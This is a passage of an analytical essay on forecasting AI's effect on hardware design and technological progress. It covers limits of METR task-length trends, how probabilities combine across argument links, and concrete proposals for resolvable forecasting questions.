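That date is doubtful for two reasons. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where the AI can run its work, see what failed and try again within seconds. Hardware work allows such fast retries only where a good simulator exists. METR also measures hours of human work, which can be a small part of the time a hardware project takes. A vibration test may need two hours of an engineer's attention but run for two weeks, so a model that did the engineer's part instantly would still have to wait for the result.

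Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. If failures are equally likely at every moment of a task, a model that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Checks can catch many failures, but checking an engine costs much more than checking a program. A job of 1,000 engineer-years also differs from one long task because hundreds of people work on different parts at once, and much of the difficulty is making the parts fit together.

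Some of a hardware engineer's work, such as writing control software, setting up simulations and analysing test data, does resemble METR's tasks, and the trend may carry over well to it. Researchers could test the rest by timing mechanical and electrical engineers on tasks of different lengths and giving the same tasks to successive AI models. A few years of results would show whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows as fast in hardware as in software.

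### Multiplying the links

The argument from superior design to faster technological progress has five links, from finding the design to speeding up enough fields. Suppose a forecaster gives each link a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Someone who finds every step likely should then consider the conclusion unlikely.

But the links are probably not independent. An AI that is very good at design may also be good at planning tests and setting up factories, so success at one link makes success at the others more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be broadly capable, in which case each link has a 95% chance, and otherwise each has 45%. The average for each link is still 70%, but the chance that all five hold rises to

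0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.40

If the links always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all of them held would be 70%. Multiplying the probabilities also works for links that are not independent, provided each 70% already assumes that the earlier links have held. Forecasters need to say whether their probabilities assume this.

Alternative routes also raise the chance. Bezos's version doesn't require a superior design, and dropping only that link gives 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24. If there are instead two routes through the first three links, such as better chips and better drugs, and both still need the last two, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 28%, assuming all the links are independent.

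The number of links depends partly on how the argument is presented. Splitting each of the five into two and giving every piece 70% would lower the overall probability to 3% without any new evidence. If the original estimates were right, each half should get about 84%. Setting a date lowers the probability further, because all the links then have to hold by that date.

### Four questions that could be settled

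A forecasting question needs a measure, a baseline, a date and a judge. For cheaper design work, a forecaster could ask whether a randomised trial published by the end of 2028 will show that an AI agent at least halves the cost of designing custom data-centre chillers. A manufacturer would randomly assign at least 40 orders, half to engineers with their existing software and half to engineers who also have the agent. The measure is the total cost per accepted design, including computing and checking, and the baseline is that cost for the engineers without the agent. Three outside engineers, who don't know which designs involved AI, would judge whether each one meets the requirements. The manufacturer would have to announce the trial before it starts, so that it can't report the trial only if the agent succeeds. If nobody runs one, the question should be void, because the lack of a trial isn't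 evidence that the agent failed.

The dispute over AlphaChip has left public test cases that can be used for a forecasting question about better designs: "By the end of 2028, will an AI system place the macros better than both human experts and the best commercial tool on at least five of the nine public combinations of chip design and technology?" "Better" means less wiring, less power and less total signal lateness in the finished layout. The baseline for each measure is the best human or commercial result obtained with software on sale in 2026. A university group that has worked with neither Google nor its critics would finish all the layouts with the same software and publish the results.

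AlphaEvolve's record suggests that a question about designs humans cannot reach needs a demanding test. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the system beat the best known result on 23 of the 67 mathematical problems in Georgiev and colleagues' study, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Yet Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. A test that gave people only a weekend to match the AI would therefore show very little about what humans cannot do.

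A stricter question would be: "By the end of 2031, will an AI-designed antenna remain unmatched after ten expert teams have each spent two years trying to equal it?" The teams would know the size limit, the frequencies and the efficiency to reach, but would not see the design. They could use any software on sale in 2026, and their best antenna would be the baseline. A national measurement laboratory would build and test every entry, and count an efficiency within one percentage point of the AI design's as a match. Even if all ten teams failed, the result would, by the earlier arithmetic, only just rule out a one-in-four chance of success for each team.

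A question about a change of pace has to cover many technologies and many years. An example is "Will 25 hardware technologies improve at least 1.5 times as fast in 2027–2036 as in 2007–2026?", measured by average yearly improvement on the logarithmic scale. The researchers who maintain a public database of technology costs, such as the Santa Fe Institute's, could set the list of technologies and the units in 2027 and judge the result in 2037. If the normal rate is 10% a year, with the variation and correlation assumed earlier, chance alone would produce a "yes" about once in 60 times.

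A "yes" would not by itself show that AI was responsible. To test that, the researchers could ask companies each year how much of their design work AI does, and check whether the technologies designed with the most AI sped up more than the others. Using a ten-year average makes the threshold hard to reach if the change comes late. If AI had no effect until 2032, the pace would have to double for the remaining five years to reach it.
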